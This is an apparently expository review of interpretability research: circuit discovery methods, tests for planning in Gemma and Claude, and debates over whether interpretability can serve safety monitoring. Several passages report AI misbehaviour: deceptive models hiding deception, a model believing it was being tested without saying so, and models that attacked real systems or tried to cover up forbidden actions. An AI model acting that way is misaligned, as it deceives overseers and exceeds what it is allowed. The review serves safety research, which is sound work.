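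In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to search for circuits. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations and uses lasso regression to predict later features from a small number of earlier ones. It needs no patching and no gradients through the model. On 17 benchmark tasks, it took 16 seconds on average, compared with 49 for a method based on integrated gradients, and made about as many errors in reconstructing the known circuits.

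Regression makes the method fast, but it finds correlations. One circuit linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to a feature for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues caution against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

CircuitLasso also shows that a paper can include experiments on a large model without tracing a circuit through several of its layers. The researchers traced a circuit of that kind only in GPT-2 small. In Gemma 2 9B, they used the method to find features at a single layer that made a job classifier rely on gender. After they removed these features and retrained the classifier, it reached 96.9% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 95.0% for a simpler probe on SAE features.

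SAEs and transcoders may not be necessary. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build their graphs from ordinary MLP neurons, citing earlier work in which neuron circuits were about as sparse as SAE circuits. Marks and colleagues had found neuron circuits to be many times larger, but the work *ADAG* cites computes importance differently, which may explain the disagreement. If its finding holds up, most of the effort that the Gemma team set out to reduce would be unnecessary.

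ADAG automates the remaining work of interpretation. It groups neurons that respond to similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output, and a language model then describes each group. A second model uses each description to predict the group's behaviour, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as human ones for what activates a group (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for its effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The team repeated its analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is more than three times the size of Gemma 9B.

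A high score means a description predicts the behaviour of one group of neurons on the prompts studied. It does not measure how much of the model's answer the labelled groups explain together, or whether the labels hold for other prompts. The evidence for automatic labelling is also still narrow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 15 reference graphs from one model, and its grouping method ignores each feature's position and the connections between features.

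## What circuit analysis can do for safety

A safety team would want to use a circuit to predict what a model will do in untested situations, so the circuit would have to hold on unfamiliar inputs. It would also have to include every route to the behaviour, because blocking one mechanism for deception achieves little if the model has another. The analysis would have to take little enough time and computation that the team could repeat it for each new model and use it on deployed ones. The IOI circuit fails to match GPT-2 small on prompts only a sentence longer than the originals, and its backup heads show how easily a search can miss an alternative route.

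In Nainani's most safety-related paper, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) say they study planning partly because hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. They take no position on whether interpretability is a good investment for safety, so any conclusion about that debate drawn from Nainani's results is an inference.

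### Telling a plan from improvisation

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance and shape the words before it to fit. Nainani and colleagues call this planning. They call it improvisation when the model chooses each word only as it writes it. To detect planning, they look for an SAE latent that passes two tests while the model predicts its next token.

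The Future-Token Encoding test checks whether the latent points to a token that the model will write later. Multiplying the latent's direction v by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary, shows which tokens the latent promotes. In the paper's examples, the future token has to be among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

Precursor Influence asks whether the latent affects the path to that token. The researchers subtract a multiple of v from the residual stream at an early position and let the model write the rest again:

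new activation = old activation − αv

The latent passes if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the future token changes, and the future token disappears. A latent that promotes the future token but matters only just before it appears counts as improvisation.

The team used SAEs with 16,384 latents for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, so a 100-token prompt gives about 43 million combinations of latent and position. (The paper's figure of 4.2 million is too low by a factor of ten.) To narrow the search, the team first finds a circuit for the next token that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when every other latent is set to zero. These circuits contain 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of latent and position, whereas one of the Gemma 9B circuits had fewer than 20 latents. Much of the difference probably comes from using zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

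### One poem in two models

The planning study tests a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead ended the line with "a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 randomly chosen poems, and it ended the line with the matching word 70% of the time.

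Nainani and colleagues gave the same prompt to Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latent passed both tests before the last word. The team then inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. Some latents responded to sounds and others to phrases of compulsion such as "had to grab", but those that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final word. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised the rhyme.

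If so, a researcher could not assume that a mechanism found in one model explains the same behaviour in another. A monitor that looked for planned words at the line break would find them in Haiku but not in Gemma, although both models rhyme.

But one poem is weak evidence for a difference between models. Even in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined. The tools also differed. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, while Gemma's SAEs had about 426,000 latents in total and covered only the MLP outputs. If the SAEs lacked a latent for the planned word, Gemma would appear to have no plan even if it had one.

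### Later tests of rhyming

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without SAEs or transcoders. They took first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight", and averaged the model's activations for each family at the last word or the line break. To make a steering vector, they multiplied the difference between two families' averages by 1.5, then added it at that one token. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

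The team also checked whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as one billion parameters, whereas Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal.

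The two results may be compatible, because Maar and colleagues looked for a planned sound and Nainani and colleagues looked for a planned word. Gemma-2-2B could select a sound early and the word "habit" only at the end, which would fit the sound latents in its circuit.

The effect of steering also has a simpler explanation than planning in some cases. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models that detects when the second line is nearly over, attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the rhyme sound from there. Altering the sound stored in the first line would change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing. The test with the deleted words is harder to explain this way, because the model no longer has a first line to attend to.

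Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, to detect an upcoming rhyme. The probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, and the gap grew from 0.11 in the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter version. But probes show only that information is present, so Precursor Influence, which also checks whether the model uses it, is the stricter test.

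### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues ran their tests on 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, and it wrote "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])". As it predicted the comma after "marks", a latent at "sorted" already promoted the "1" near the end. When the team suppressed that token's latents, the model closed the bracket instead, and the code failed its tests.

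The method labelled 13 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the model sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. The other 36 received neither label. Some cases were "can't say" because the future token already appeared in the prompt, so the latent might have been tracking it. In others, steering reduced the output to nonsense, such as the word "the" repeated many times. A safety team could not treat such cases as evidence that a model has no plan.

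Even the positive labels are uncertain. Changing the next token usually changes much of what follows. In the sorting example, closing the bracket is enough to remove the "1". A latent that promotes the comma for an unrelated reason, and happens to have "1" among its top ten tokens, would pass both tests. This is a realistic worry because the team found latents that passed even though only one of their top ten tokens related to the task. Steering equally hard on unrelated latents would show how often such false positives occur, but the paper reports no such control.

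The team applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to the instruction-tuned version, which adds another source of error. Earlier work suggests that SAEs usually transfer between the two, but some mismatch is possible.

The team also compared the two versions of the model. The base version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. This may mean that it plans less well, or that the planning problems were harder. In one planning problem, the correct formula was n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The base model had latents for the "2" it needed but also for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When the team suppressed the minus-sign latents, the model wrote the right one. This is close to what safety researchers would want from a circuit, since the analysis found a cause of the error, and removing that cause corrected the error.

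The method is far from a practical monitor. The experiments took 250 GPU-hours for a two-billion-parameter model, nearly all of them for steering. The method also works only on finished text, because the researchers need to know which future tokens to look for. They suggest a live version could flag latents for tokens absent from the prompt, but they had not built one.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

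Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for deep understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argues that behaviour alone is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would hide its deception, and he compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other flaws before a model's release, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he concedes that a gap remains between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

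The dictionary error in Gemma 9B supports Amodei's hope, since Nainani and co-authors found it through a circuit and the original prompts would not have revealed it. S2 Hacking counts against that hope. It shows that a circuit can pass its tests and still lack a connection that matters on other prompts, and a brain scan with the same weakness would give false reassurance.

Cammarata makes a more recent argument for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that modern networks are much less tangled than researchers believed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at the company Goodfire, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. If the hypothesis is right, studies like Nainani's could avoid SAEs and the errors they introduce. But interpretable parts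 would not be enough, as the well-labelled heads of the IOI circuit show.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole approach is unlikely to succeed. They compare a model to the weather, a complex system that nobody predicts by following individual molecules. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a file that runs to terabytes, including rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As evidence of the approach's poor record, they cite Google DeepMind researchers who spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The parts the researchers identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

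The IOI results look like another example of the same problem, in a model hundreds of times smaller. But Nainani and colleagues also found why the circuit failed, and repaired it by adding the missing connections. A simplified explanation also helped to find the dictionary error, which is a rare case. So simplification does lose exceptions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but it can suggest where to look for them.

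Their alternative is representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing circuits. They report using it to make models more honest and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge. The method doesn't require a complete circuit, but researchers would still have to check that a pattern found on one set of prompts has the same effect on others.

### The pragmatic turn

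Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken a middle position. In March 2025 it gave SAEs a lower priority after disappointing results. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. They choose problems where interpretability has an advantage over other methods, and judge progress by measurable results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

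The planning study suggests why this position is attractive. A complete account was out of reach even for short programs and a small model, yet a partial one was enough to correct a formula. But S2 Hacking suggests that relying on measurable results is risky, because a circuit can score well for the wrong reason.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks but now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic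 needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Some of the team's tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Amodei's goal for 2027 looks distant.

Nainani's results partly support this change. A method that takes hundreds of GPU-hours and leaves most of its cases unlabelled cannot monitor a deployed model. But the team also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and a description of what a model represents may not be enough for that. The minus-sign experiment worked because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

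The same distinction applies to one of Anthropic's newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description can reveal a belief without showing whether that belief affected the model's behaviour. Precursor Influence is one test that could help settle this.

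Simpler tools may be enough for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer with labelled data has little reason to prefer them for that job. They were more useful for examining models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which testing only the model's answers could miss.
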